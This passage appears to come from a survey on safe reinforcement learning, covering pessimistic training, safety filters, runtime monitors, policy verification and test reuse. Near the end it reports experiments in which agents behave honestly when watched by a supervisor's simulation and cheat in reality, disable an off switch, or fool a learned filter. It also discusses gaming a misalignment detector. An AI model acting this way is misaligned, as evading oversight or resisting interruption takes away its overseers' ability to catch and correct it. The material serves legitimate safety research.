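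Researchers tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, with ten trials per policy. On both, domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but clearly broke it on the real machine, while SPiDR stayed within it.

The caution did little harm to performance. On the Go1, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward moving from simulation to reality. On the car, the cautious policy scored higher because it drove more slowly and stopped at the target, while the other overshot. A third method, RAMU, trains for robustness around a single simulator. Its policies followed commands in only 12% of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest. As and colleagues suspect that RAMU needed random simulators too, so its failure is weak evidence against robust training in general.

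They also compared two cruder forms of pessimism. The first was domain randomisation, which trains the agent on a wider range of simulators. They varied the car's throttle setting between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in steps to 0.1–0.9, but the agent still broke the limit in a simulated test. The second was a stricter limit during training, which reduced the costs on the real car, but not enough, even when the limit was set to zero.

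A stricter limit applies the same pessimism everywhere, including where the simulators are reliable, so the agent gives up reward for little added safety. SPiDR can also make the agent too cautious, though to a lesser degree, because it steers the agent away from places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

The value of λ determines how often that happens. Simulation alone isn't enough to choose it, so As and colleagues recommend starting on the real robot with a large value and lowering it until the measured cost approaches the limit. The first run is then the most cautious, and later runs recover reward. If the starting value is too small, though, the first run can be unsafe.

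### Meeting the limit in every sampled model

A more direct approach is to draw a number of complete models and require the policy to be safe in each. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this for an agent that keeps learning in the real environment. If f₁ to f_M are the sampled models, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected return under its average model, subject to

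C(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every m,

where Δ is a safety margin that allows for the difference between reality and the nearest sample.

Each sample is a whole environment, so this method can avoid the impossible combinations that rectangularity allows. There might be wind on the first bridge in one sample and on the second bridge in another, and the route meets a 6% limit in both if the margin is small enough. The danger is that no sample resembles reality, so the theorem requires enough samples for at least one to be close. That number can be very large.

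In practice, far fewer models seemed to be enough. Vignola and colleagues used 30 models for two simulated balancing tasks and compared three ways of drawing them. Final rewards were similar across the three methods, between −185 and −196 on one task and about −275 on the other. With two of the methods, the agent stayed within the limit on both tasks. With the third, it exceeded a limit of 1.5 on one task, by an average of 0.025 at its worst moments. When they applied the limit only to the average model, the agent broke it on both tasks.

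They also tested a neural-network version, which the theorem doesn't cover, on a real race car over 75 episodes. With five models, it stayed within the limit and collected more reward than the policy it started with. In a simulated task, using more models kept the agent further below the limit but slightly lowered performance. Five models were already safe in that task, so adding more made the agent more cautious than necessary.

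An agent can become less cautious as it collects more data, because the sampled models become more alike and policies that once looked dangerous become acceptable. But the delivery robot shows how this can stall. If it always takes the road, it never gathers data about the bridge, and the 5% worst case doesn't change.

Vignola and colleagues deal with this by requiring each policy to visit enough uncertain situations while staying safe in every sampled model. Exploration stops when no such policy is left. Even then, the theorem guarantees a nearly optimal result only among policies the agent can reach from its starting point through a continuous series of safe ones. If every path to a better policy passes through policies that might be unsafe, the agent remains too cautious however long it learns. A few supervised crossings of the bridge would solve the robot's problem, but someone outside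 the training process has to arrange them.

### Learning from a fixed record

Some agents can't collect new data. They learn from a record of past behaviour, such as a hospital's treatment logs, and their learned model is unreliable where the record has little data. *MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020), an influential answer to this problem, trains several models on the same data and marks a state-action pair as unknown if the models disagree by more than a threshold. In the pessimistic model, any unknown pair ends the run with a large penalty.

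If the delivery records contain only trips by road, the models may well disagree about the bridge. The robot then treats crossing the bridge as a disaster, although the data contain no evidence against it. That is sensible when a mistake would be serious, but how cautious the robot becomes depends on the habits of whoever produced the records. SPiDR's penalty grows gradually with disagreement instead of switching on at a threshold, and it is added to the safety cost, whereas MOReL's lowers the return.

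### Improvement over an existing policy

A pessimistic model can make a new policy look bad simply because it makes every policy look bad. In 2016 Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow suggested comparing the new policy with the one already in use, in the same environment (*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*). If π_B is the existing policy, the objective is

maximise over π: min over P in U of [ J(π, P) − J(π_B, P) ].

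Suppose a robot's current policy crosses a bridge where the chance of a fall is between 0 and 20%. A successful delivery is worth 10 and a fall is worth 0. A new policy crosses the same bridge but then takes a quicker street, which makes a delivery worth 11. If the chance of a fall is q, the new policy is better by 11(1 − q) − 10(1 − q) = 1 − q, which is at least 0.8 in every environment in the set. But a cautious engineer who compares the new policy's worst-case return of 8.8 with the old policy's best case of 10 will keep the old policy. That comparison uses a 20% chance of a fall for the new policy and 0% for the old one, even though both cross the same bridge.

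The uncertainty about the bridge affects both policies, so most of it cancels out. When no change is a sure improvement, the best choice under this objective is to keep the existing policy, which scores zero. If the set of models includes the true one, the expected return therefore can't fall below the existing policy's. But Petrik and colleagues proved that the exact problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves large cases efficiently, and they used an approximation.

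The comparison covers only the return. If the existing policy takes the road, switching to the original bridge raises the return by at least 2.5 in every environment, but the chance of falling may exceed the 2% limit. An operator who cares about falls also has to keep the limit or compare the chances of falling in a similar way.

### Is pessimism always the safe side?

Pessimism can at worst waste some reward, as people often assume, if the set of environments used in training contains the real one, the limits include every serious harm, and at least one policy meets those limits. When one of these conditions fails, pessimism can make the agent more dangerous.

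In the icy road example, the engineers studied the bridge carefully and allowed for up to a 5% chance of a fall, but they overlooked the hazard on the road and assumed that nobody falls there. Because their model was pessimistic only about the bridge, training moved the robot towards the road. If the real chances of a fall are 1.5% on the bridge and 3% on the road, this doubles the number of falls.

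Better knowledge of the ice wouldn't solve the whole problem. Suppose both routes are modelled correctly, but the road has many more pedestrians and no limit covers hitting one. The robot would calculate the risk of falls correctly and still switch to the road, where it is more likely to hurt someone. The experiments above weren't designed to measure whether guarding against one hazard increased another, so they can't show how common this is.

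Adding a limit on collisions may leave no acceptable policy. The bridge exceeds the limit on falls in the worst case, and the road exceeds the limit on collisions. A delivery robot can wait at the depot until someone resolves the conflict, but a drone in flight or a collision-avoidance system must always choose some action, even when none is acceptable. The check of ACAS X found billions of situations with no safe advisory.

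The methods in this section mostly assume that some policy can meet their safety requirements. Vignola and colleagues assume that at least one policy is safe in every model they initially consider possible, and As and colleagues assume that some policy meets the penalised limit. When the assumption fails, training can still produce a policy, but without the promised safety. This may have happened with the race car when the limit was zero. The algorithm failed to find a policy that met that limit, and the policy it produced broke even the original, looser limit on the real car.

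Engineers therefore need to decide in advance what the agent should do when no option meets the safety limit in the worst case. Suppose a robot can take a bridge or an icy road, and its chance of a fall must stay below 2%. The uncertainty set allows a chance of up to 5% on the bridge and 4% on the road, so neither route meets the limit in the worst case. The best estimates are 1.5% for the bridge and 3% for the road. If the robot picks the route with the lower worst case, it takes the road. That reduces the worst-case chance of a fall from 5% to 4%, but doubles the expected number of falls if the best estimates are right.

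## What happens when a safety filter and the agent inside it rely on different models?

Engineers have so far mostly checked a whole policy before deployment and either accepted or rejected it. A safety filter, also called a shield, instead checks each action while the agent runs. The agent proposes an action, and the filter lets it through or replaces it. Because the filter has its own model of the environment, it can prevent accidents even if the agent trained in a poor simulator. But an agent that trained without the filter may keep proposing actions that the filter never allows.

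### How a safety filter works

A filter has to check whether a safe way out will remain after the agent's action, not only whether the next moment is safe. A drone flying fast towards a wall is still in open air, but it may already be too late to turn.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests two kinds of safety filter. One simulates the proposed action followed by a backup policy, and allows the action if the simulated robot reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still. The other uses a neural network that has learned to estimate which states the robot can still stay safe from, so it sometimes makes mistakes.

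Filters also differ in how they change the agent's choice. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. The filter in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) replaces the agent's proposed action with the closest one from which a backup policy stays safe under every plausible model in a set. Its safety guarantee assumes that this set contains the real dynamics with high probability. The guarantee also covers only a fixed number of steps, because a system with unbounded random disturbances may eventually leave any safe region.

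Sometimes every action breaks the limit, as in the last section's choice between a bridge and an icy road with worst-case chances of a fall of 5% and 4%. In that case, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) falls back on the safest action, the road. It also describes a relative rule, which allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action).

With δ = 1, the robot must take the road, and with δ = 0.5, it may take either route. Both rules always leave the agent at least one action, but here neither can keep the risk below 2%.

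### Robust shielding

Many filters need exact transition probabilities, which engineers rarely have. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build a filter from data instead.

The first step is to try every action in every state many times and count what happens next. The counts give a range for each transition probability, called a Clopper-Pearson interval. If the robot falls once in 100 crossings, the 95% interval for the chance of a fall runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. Ten falls in 1,000 crossings give the same estimate of 1% but a narrower interval of 0.5% to 1.8%.

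These intervals form the uncertainty set of a robust MDP. If there are ψ transitions and each interval has at most a τ chance of missing the true probability, all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − ψτ. With 1,000 transitions, 95% confidence overall requires 99.995% confidence in each interval.

Counting can't prove that a transition never happens, so the engineers have to know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists. If that minimum is 1%, and the lower limits on the probabilities of the outcomes they have seen add up to more than 99%, then less than 1% is left, which is too little for an unseen outcome.

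The next step is to calculate β, the upper bound on the worst-case chance of failure from the coverage argument.

The filter then gives the agent a violation budget, which is the chance of failure it may still use up. The budget starts at the operator's limit. At each step, the agent chooses its action probabilities and assigns a budget v(s′) to each possible next state. No state can have a budget below β(s′), and a failed state always has a budget of 1. If y is the current budget, the filter allows the choice when

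Σ over actions a of π(a) × [ max over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) v(s′) ] ≤ y.

On the two-span bridge, the worst-case chance of a fall is 2% on the first span and 3% on the second. If the limit for the whole bridge is 6% and v is the risk allowed on the second span, the robot may start across when 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × v ≤ 0.06, so v can be up to 4.08%. That is 1.08 percentage points above the second span's 3%. If that span also has a faster lane with a worst-case chance of a fall of 8%, the robot can pick that lane at random on up to 21% of its crossings.

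Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy this filter allows meets the limit throughout the uncertainty set. They also prove that if β is exact and the filter doesn't merge states in a way that hides relevant differences, the best policy it allows earns as much return as the best policy that meets the limit throughout the set. An earlier filter for the same kind of model was also safe, but stricter than necessary.

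The guarantee carries over to the real environment, with the stated confidence, if the samples came from that environment and its probabilities haven't changed.

### Do the intervals matter in practice?

A simpler filter would treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Suppose the real chance of a fall is 3%, above the 2% limit. The robot would still have about a 42% chance of falling at most twice in 100 test crossings, and the simpler filter would then allow the bridge. The robust filter would block it whatever the result, because even 100 crossings without a fall leave an upper limit of 3.6%. It would also block an acceptable bridge until the engineers had collected more data.

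Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared the two approaches on six small simulated tasks, including two versions of the game Pacman, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. The permitted chance of failure ranged from 1% to 50%, and the robust filters had an overall confidence of 95%. With small and moderate samples, the filter based on frequencies earned high rewards but often exceeded the limit. The robust filters met the limits, and their rewards approached those of a filter given the true probabilities as the number of samples increased.

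In a version of Pacman where the player sometimes slips, the smallest samples were not enough to build a robust filter. The intervals were so wide that no policy could meet even a 50% limit in the worst case.

Each evaluation used 15 episodes, with results averaged over three training runs. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes would get through 15 without a failure about 46% of the time. So although the experiment is good evidence that frequencies alone are unreliable, the evidence that the robust filter is safe at the strictest limits comes mainly from the proof.

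### A safe robot that never delivers

Suppose the delivery robot was trained in the simulator where the bridge has a 1% chance of a fall, and engineers then add a filter that assumes a 5% chance. The robot proposes the bridge, and the filter substitutes "wait". Waiting changes nothing, so the robot proposes the bridge again, and this repeats until the trip is over. The filter prevents a fall, as intended, but the robot earns 0, when the road would have earned 7.

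Physical robots can have a similar problem, called chattering, in which a controller keeps pushing against a limit and the filter keeps pushing it back. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, flew a small Crazyflie drone with a controller trained without the safety filter. The filter's corrections made the drone follow its path poorly. A controller trained with the filter flew the drone more smoothly and accurately.

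A safety filter can enforce its constraints and still cause a crash or a fall that those constraints don't rule out. In *Certify, Then Select*, Moroncelli and Roveda (2026) added filters to already trained policies in simulation. A four-rotor drone never entered its no-fly zone, but it crashed in 56% of episodes because the filter's changes to its thrust disrupted the rest of the flight. A humanoid with a limit on its effort fell in 74% of episodes when the filter scaled down its torques.

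Filters can also help a policy that does not account for them. In the same study, a robot arm had to move a can under five different constraints. It completed the task while satisfying the constraint in 0 to 34% of episodes without a filter, depending on the constraint, and in 37 to 61% with one. Small corrections by the filter may be harmless, but large ones can put the robot in a situation its training didn't cover.

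Moroncelli and Roveda's remedy is to generate eight short plans with the policy, discard those that fail the safety check, and choose the most promising of the rest. This raised the drone's success rate from 44% to 68%. The rate rose to 93% when they also looked further ahead to check that the policy would keep producing safe plans. But the policy has to produce a suitable plan at least occasionally, so a delivery robot that proposes the bridge every time would still be stuck.

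### Training with the filter switched on

If the robot trains with the filter, it can learn that proposing the bridge achieves nothing. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tested two agents on the two-player game Snake, both with a shield on. The agent trained without the shield won 54 of 100 games, and the one trained with it won 96. Oh and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training with the filter does not reduce long-run performance. They require that failure never happens, and they define a perfect filter as one that blocks an action only if it could take the agent to a state with no guaranteed way to avoid failure.

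Any policy running inside a perfect filter takes only safe actions, so its return can't exceed that of the best safe policy. The filter never blocks the best safe policy, so that policy gets the same return with or without the filter. The best return with the filter therefore equals the best safe return. This proof also assumes that training starts from safe states, that the environment and the filter don't change, and that the agent uses the same filter in deployment.

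In two simulated driving tasks, Oh and colleagues recorded no safety violations during training with the filter that simulates a backup policy. Some violations occurred with the neural-network filter, but fewer than with either of two standard training methods that used no filter. With either filter, the final returns matched or exceeded those of the standard methods. The simulation-based filter relied on an accurate simulation of a benchmark task, so the experiment doesn't measure how much an incorrect filter would reduce performance.

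A filter that is too pessimistic is not perfect in this sense. Training with it can raise the delivery robot's return from 0 to 7, but the robot won't get the 9.85 it would earn by crossing the real bridge.

### Which learning algorithms adapt to the filter?

Training with the filter on doesn't guarantee that the agent learns to work with it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this with a modified-action MDP, which is an ordinary MDP with one added function. That function, P_A(a | π, s), gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. For the delivery robot at the depot, the filter replaces "bridge" with "wait", so the probability of waiting is the policy's probability of choosing "wait" plus its probability of choosing "bridge".

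Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the return Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. After each step, it moves this estimate towards

R + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the maximum over all next actions, including those the filter would block. It therefore learns as if there were no filter, provided the agent records the action it actually carried out. Langlois and Everitt prove that it then converges to the policy that would be best without a filter, as long as the agent keeps carrying out every action in every state.

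A filter that always blocks the bridge breaks this last condition, so the robot's estimate for the bridge never changes. Suppose the estimate is 9.9 from earlier training in the simulator and γ is 0.99. Waiting then seems worth 0.99 × 9.9 ≈ 9.8, because the robot expects to cross the bridge at the next step. The robot will wait instead of taking the road for 7, even if the filter removes the bridge from the robot's options. If the estimate for the bridge had started at 0, the robot would have learned to take the road.

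The agent can avoid this by recording the action it proposed instead of the one it carried out. The filter then becomes part of the environment, as in Oh and colleagues' proof. The robot learns that proposing the bridge leaves it at the depot. That proposal is worth at most 0.99 × 7 = 6.93, so the robot takes the road.

Langlois and Everitt also examine two versions of Sarsa, an algorithm that estimates future reward from the agent's next action instead of the best possible one. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the action the policy would have chosen, so it ignores the filter just as Q-learning does. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action the agent actually carries out next, so it accounts for future interventions but not for one at the current step. A robot using it could learn to avoid a street that leads to a blocked bridge, but might still wait at the bridge once it got there. Evolution strategies, which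 try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, adapt fully to the filter.

Adapting fully is not always desirable. In one experiment, the agent can do a task in a simulation or in reality. Completing the task honestly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor stops the real task and the agent gets −3. All 100 training runs of each algorithm led to the same behaviour.

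| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In simulation | In reality | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat, but the supervisor stops it | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat, but the supervisor stops it | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Would try to cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task honestly | Cheats | 3 |

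The evolution strategy found a policy that behaves well in the supervisor's model and cheats in reality, which it can do because it can tell the two apart. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable here despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. They also point to an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter.

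Two further tests show why no single algorithm is best for every kind of intervention. In the first, a supervisor may interrupt the agent unless it disables its off switch. In the second, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Those trained with empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Designers can get the desired behavior in both tests if they decide which interventions the agent should treat as part of its environment.

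### What if the agent later runs without the filter?

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that an agent can come to depend on its filter and perform poorly without it. Suppose the agent controlling a delivery robot drives at full speed towards pedestrian crossings during training, and the filter always brakes in time. The reward depends only on what the robot does after the filter steps in, so the agent gets no extra reward for learning to brake by itself. Oh and colleagues' theorem applies to the agent and filter together, so the agent alone may still be dangerous.

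One remedy is to penalise the agent whenever the filter intervenes. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract from the reward a multiple of the squared difference between the proposed action and the corrected one. In theory, with this penalty and the filter on, the best policy never proposes an action that needs correcting, but training may not find that policy, and the result depends on the size of the penalty. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* uses a fixed penalty of 100 for every action the shield blocks, so the agent can learn that an action is dangerous without carrying it out.

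Q-learning is indifferent to interventions, so the agent learns to act as if the filter weren't there. This can be another solution only if the agent has experienced what each action really does. If the filter always brakes at crossings, the robot never finds out what happens when the filter doesn't brake.

Training with a filter can also have side effects while the filter is still on. The filter in *ShieldNN* (2020) reduced collisions with obstacles by at least 99.4% when the researchers added it to three trained driving agents. But agents that trained with the filter hit the curb more often than agents that trained without it, probably because avoiding obstacles pushed the car towards the edge of the road.

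Switching to a stricter filter can also cause problems. A robot that learned to use the bridge under a 6% limit will get stuck at the depot if engineers lower the limit to 2%. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a touchdown game, calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because each policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary interventions.

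### Checking the filter's model during use

A filter's proof can be correct even if its model is wrong. ModelPlex, Mitsch and Platzer's method, turns a verified model into two checks that run alongside the agent. The controller monitor checks whether the proof allows the proposed action. The model monitor checks whether what happened next fits the model's equations.

Suppose a car is moving at 10 metres per second and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for half a second. The model predicts a speed of 11 metres per second and a distance of 5.25 metres. If the measurements disagree, the model monitor reports a violation. Real measurements are never exact, so a useful model has to allow for some error. The monitors come with proofs that they check the model correctly, although some versions raise false alarms.

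Fulton and Platzer used these monitors in the cruise-control experiment from the first section, where the algorithm lifts its restrictions after a violation. But a safe-distance rule may still be useful when the model is slightly wrong, and lifting it gives the agent no new protection.

The safety theorem assumes that the car starts in a state the proof covers, that the agent can observe the full state, and that the model allows the real response to every permitted action. This last condition is coverage again. The theorem no longer guarantees safety once a violation occurs.

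Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the agent for returning to conditions that fit the model. The number of starting states that led to a crash fell from 3 to 2 with random disturbances at 5% of steps, from 18 to 16 at 25%, and from 41 to 34 at 50%. These differences are small and come from a simple simulation, so the benefit is uncertain.

A monitor detects a wrong model only after something unexpected has happened, which may be too late. If the map omits a fence, every observation can fit the model until the robot hits the fence. Wrong probabilities are even harder to detect. One fall doesn't contradict a model that allows a 5% chance of a fall on each trip, so it takes many trips to detect that the real chance is 8%.

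### Keeping several models

Engineers can prepare for some errors in a model in advance. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer introduced verification-preserving model updates, which take a model and its safety proof and produce a changed model with a new proof. One update adds a disturbance to the equations of motion and adjusts the controller to leave more room. Another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle.

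The result is a list of candidate models, each with its own proof. At every step, the agent can take only actions that are safe in all remaining candidates. The agent drops a candidate from the list if an observation contradicts it.

Suppose a robot travelling at 4 metres per second might be on a dry, wet or icy road, where it can brake at 4, 2 or 1 metres per second squared, respectively. It would need 2, 4 or 8 metres to stop, so it must at first keep 8 metres clear. If it brakes briefly and slows at 4 metres per second squared, it can rule out the wet and icy models and keep only 2 metres clear. An agent can also choose safe actions to tell the candidate models apart. Fulton and Platzer prove that this eventually eliminates every wrong model if, for each wrong model, every state has an action that is safe under all the candidates and whose result would rule that model out.

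In a cruise-control simulation with an unknown error in the car's acceleration, this method had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, while the 2018 method had 204. This method also earned more reward.

The guarantee holds only if one candidate model is accurate and, at every step, at least one action is safe in all the remaining candidates. If the robot can actually brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs 16 metres to stop. Its first attempt to brake would contradict all three models, but by then it might have only 8 metres left.

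The accurate model also has to stay accurate. A robot that rules out ice on a dry street may then turn onto an icy one. In another simulation, a car passed through an intersection and then approached a pedestrian crossing, and Fulton and Platzer restored the full list of models at the start of each stage. This works only if engineers know when conditions might change.

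## Should an agent be trained on the model that will be used to check it?

An agent that trains with its safety filter on can learn to stop proposing actions that the filter blocks. Developers could also train the agent on the whole assurance model, so that it learns to pass the check. The delivery robot would then propose the road instead of the bridge and pass at the first attempt.

A filter still blocks dangerous actions after the agent has adapted to it. A test only measures the agent, and the result may mean less once the agent has trained on the test.

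### Making policies easier to verify

Training and checking an agent on the same model can make some proofs possible that otherwise wouldn't be. A policy is usually a neural network, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains why networks are hard to verify. In the worst case, the time an exact method needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods calculate a range that is sure to contain the network's outputs, but the range may be too wide to show whether the policy is safe, and it gets wider when the proof covers many steps. A verifier can therefore fail to approve a policy even when it is safe in the assurance model.

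One remedy is certified training, which puts the verifier's bounds into the training objective so that the agent learns a policy for which those bounds are tight. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that this can produce networks that are much easier to verify. A simpler method is to search for counterexamples and train on them, but according to the same tutorial, this alone often isn't enough.

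### How Trainify works

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues) trains the policy on the same simplified states that the verifier uses. In one example, a car in a valley has to build up enough speed to reach a hilltop. Its state is a position and a velocity. *Trainify* divides the possible states into boxes, such as all positions from 0 to 0.2 with velocities from 0 to 0.02. The network receives only the bounds of the box the car is in, so it picks the same action for every state inside.

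The verifier then needs to run the network only once per box to get an action. It uses the car's equations of motion to calculate where that action could lead. If the action in this box is a push of 0.001, the next position is between 0 and 0.22 and the next velocity is between −0.0015 and 0.0189. Every box that overlaps these ranges counts as a possible next state. Repeating the calculation gives a finite map of everything the car might do. A program called a model checker can search the whole map and prove, for example, that the car always reaches the hilltop.

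The map also includes some movements that can't happen, because the calculated range rarely lines up with the boxes. If a proof fails, Trainify splits the boxes where it failed into smaller ones and trains the policy again. It doesn't check whether the failure is real, which adds some extra rounds of training. It stops when it has proved every required property.

Jin and colleagues tried this on six control tasks, with 16 combinations of network and property. Trainify verified all 16. For policies from conventional training, they used a separate tool, Verisig 2.0, which verified 8. This comparison overstates Trainify's advantage, because Verisig doesn't support the property in 6 of the other 8 cases. Of the 10 cases that both tools support, Trainify verified all 10 and Verisig verified 8. Verisig's results were inconclusive for the other 2, and simulations showed that those policies sometimes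 missed their target.

Verification was often faster too. For the hilltop property and the larger of two networks, it took 29 seconds per round with Trainify and 3,709 seconds with Verisig. On one small network for another task, though, Trainify took 89 seconds and Verisig under 5.

Trainify's policies earned about as much reward as conventional ones, doing slightly better in four comparisons, equally well in four and slightly worse in two. Both of the worse results came from the task in which the conventional policies missed the target, so the conventional policies earned their extra reward while breaking a requirement.

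### Errors in the shared model

Trainify assumes that the equations of motion are known and uses the same ones for training and verification. If the real car has a weaker engine than the one in the equations, the training and the proof are wrong in the same way, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

If Singh's walking robots had been checked on the same rebuilt simulators used to train them, the policies that fell in every episode in the separate physics model would have passed under a 2% limit. The simulators also missed most falls when given the robot's true movements up to that point, predicting a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases.

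Some parts of a model are safer than others to use for both training and checking. Trainify's boxes don't give the agent an error to exploit, because the verifier allows for every state inside each box. The risk comes from the equations, so engineers could train with the boxes and one set of equations, then rebuild the map with more pessimistic equations for the final proof. Jin and colleagues didn't try this, but each box would still have a single action, which is the main advantage of their method.

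### Which checks survive optimisation?

A sound proof over a set that covers the real environment holds for every policy that passes, even if the developers trained directly on the proof. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues make the same point about statistics in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). If a sample is large enough to guarantee accurate results for every function in a class at once, analysts can choose among those functions however they like.

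Other checks leave gaps that training can find. A sampled test covers only the sampled cases, a learned model has errors, and a proxy measures something that usually goes with safety but isn't the same thing. Researchers often use sampling because formal verification is hard to scale to systems with many dimensions. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) points out that sampling gives no formal guarantee.

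### A proof inside a learned model

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents CAROL, a method that learns a model and a policy together. It uses that model to prove how much reward the policy will still earn if its sensors are slightly wrong.

In a simplified version of the paper's example, a system starts in state 1, and its policy always picks an action equal to the state it observes. The next state and the reward both equal the current state plus the action. With perfect sensors, the policy earns 2 and then 4, for a total of 6. If the sensor can be off by up to 0.5 in either direction, the total can be anywhere from 4 to 8, so the certificate guarantees at least 4. CAROL calculates ranges like this through its learned model, with an allowance for the model's errors. During training, it penalises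 the gap between the ordinary reward and the guaranteed one.

Yang and colleagues certified policies for four simulated robots, first using the model each policy had trained with, then using five models trained separately, on data from random policies. They plot both sets of results without giving exact values, and describe CAROL's certified rewards under the separate models as "slightly worse yet comparable".

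The small drop suggests that the policies didn't rely heavily on errors in their own models. But the separate models aren't fully independent, because they use the same network design. Their data also come from robots moving at random, which may never reach some situations that a trained robot does.

Both sets of certificates are narrow. They allow for sensor errors of 1/255, although the policies were trained with errors of 0.05 to 0.075. With the jointly learned models, CAROL could no longer give a good certificate at 10 steps for one robot and 20 for another, but a full episode lasts 1,000 steps. The allowance for model error covers 90% of predictions, so the guaranteed chance that it covers 10 in a row is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The theorem subtracts a further penalty for this, which grows with the number of steps.

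The policies did better than the certificates alone would suggest. When Yang and colleagues attacked the sensors in the original environment, CAROL's average reward on a four-legged robot fell from 5,697 to 5,362, while that of the algorithm they built it on fell from 4,052 to 406. Training on a shared, imperfect model can therefore make a policy more robust, even if the certificate from that model is weak evidence.

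### What happens when developers reuse a test?

If developers submit 20 unsafe policies, each with an independent 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

To bring this down to 5%, the engineers need a test that each unsafe policy has only about a 0.25% chance of passing. For the robot's 2% limit, that means 297 crossings without a fall instead of 149. The stricter test also raises more false alarms. A bridge with a 1.5% chance of a fall would pass about one time in 90 instead of one in ten.

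This calculation assumes new crossings for every policy. If the developers reuse the same simulated crossings and adjust the policy after each result, the policy can gradually come to fit those crossings. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem with random data. They created a training set and a test set of 10,000 examples each, with 10,000 random features per example and random labels, so no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. They kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets. They had used the test set only to confirm their choice of features, but that was enough to make its score misleading. Machine learning competitions have the same problem, and *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that scores on a reused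 test set are often too high compared with scores on a set used only once.

The damage depends on how much the developers learn from each result. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the earlier results could have come out in N different ways, the chance of a misleading next result is at most N times what it would be with fresh data. If developers learn only whether a policy passed, and stop at the first pass, the only possible history before each attempt is a run of failures, so N is 1. If they see a score with 100 possible values, N is 100¹⁹ before the twentieth attempt, and the bound is useless.

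Engineers can therefore keep a test reliable for more uses by revealing less about its results. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout algorithm compares each result on the training data with the result on the test data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the test result with random noise added. In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the false 63% accuracy.

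The alternative is to use a new test set for each policy, which takes a lot of data. Estimating the failure rates of 20 successive policies to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence in all 20, takes about 167,000 trials, compared with about 4,600 for a single policy. These figures use a formula from *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019).

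### Saving the test for the end

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that developers should use a test for misalignment to reject finished systems and never to train them. In its example, developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, meaning one that pursues what they intend, and only 10% of the ideas work. Their test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change would let a misaligned AI pass.

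If the developers train the AI to pass, they probably get the same AI with a small change, so the chance that it is aligned is still about 10%. If they instead discard each AI that fails and try another idea, the chance rises to 50%, because out of 100 AIs, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass.

In this example, the 50% applies regardless of the number of attempts, because each idea works or fails independently. One commenter objected that in practice the ideas may well succeed or fail together. Suppose it is equally likely that half the ideas work or that none do. An AI that passes on the first attempt is then 75% likely to be aligned. If the first 19 attempts fail and the twentieth passes, the chance that the AI is aligned is below 0.01%, because 19 straight failures would be very unlikely if half the ideas worked.

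A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects a strict division between training and testing. Ordinary training objectives already include many things that correlate with alignment. Developers must choose which of these to train on and which to hold back, and that choice affects how well they can measure alignment and how much retraining costs.

### Training Claude on cases like the test

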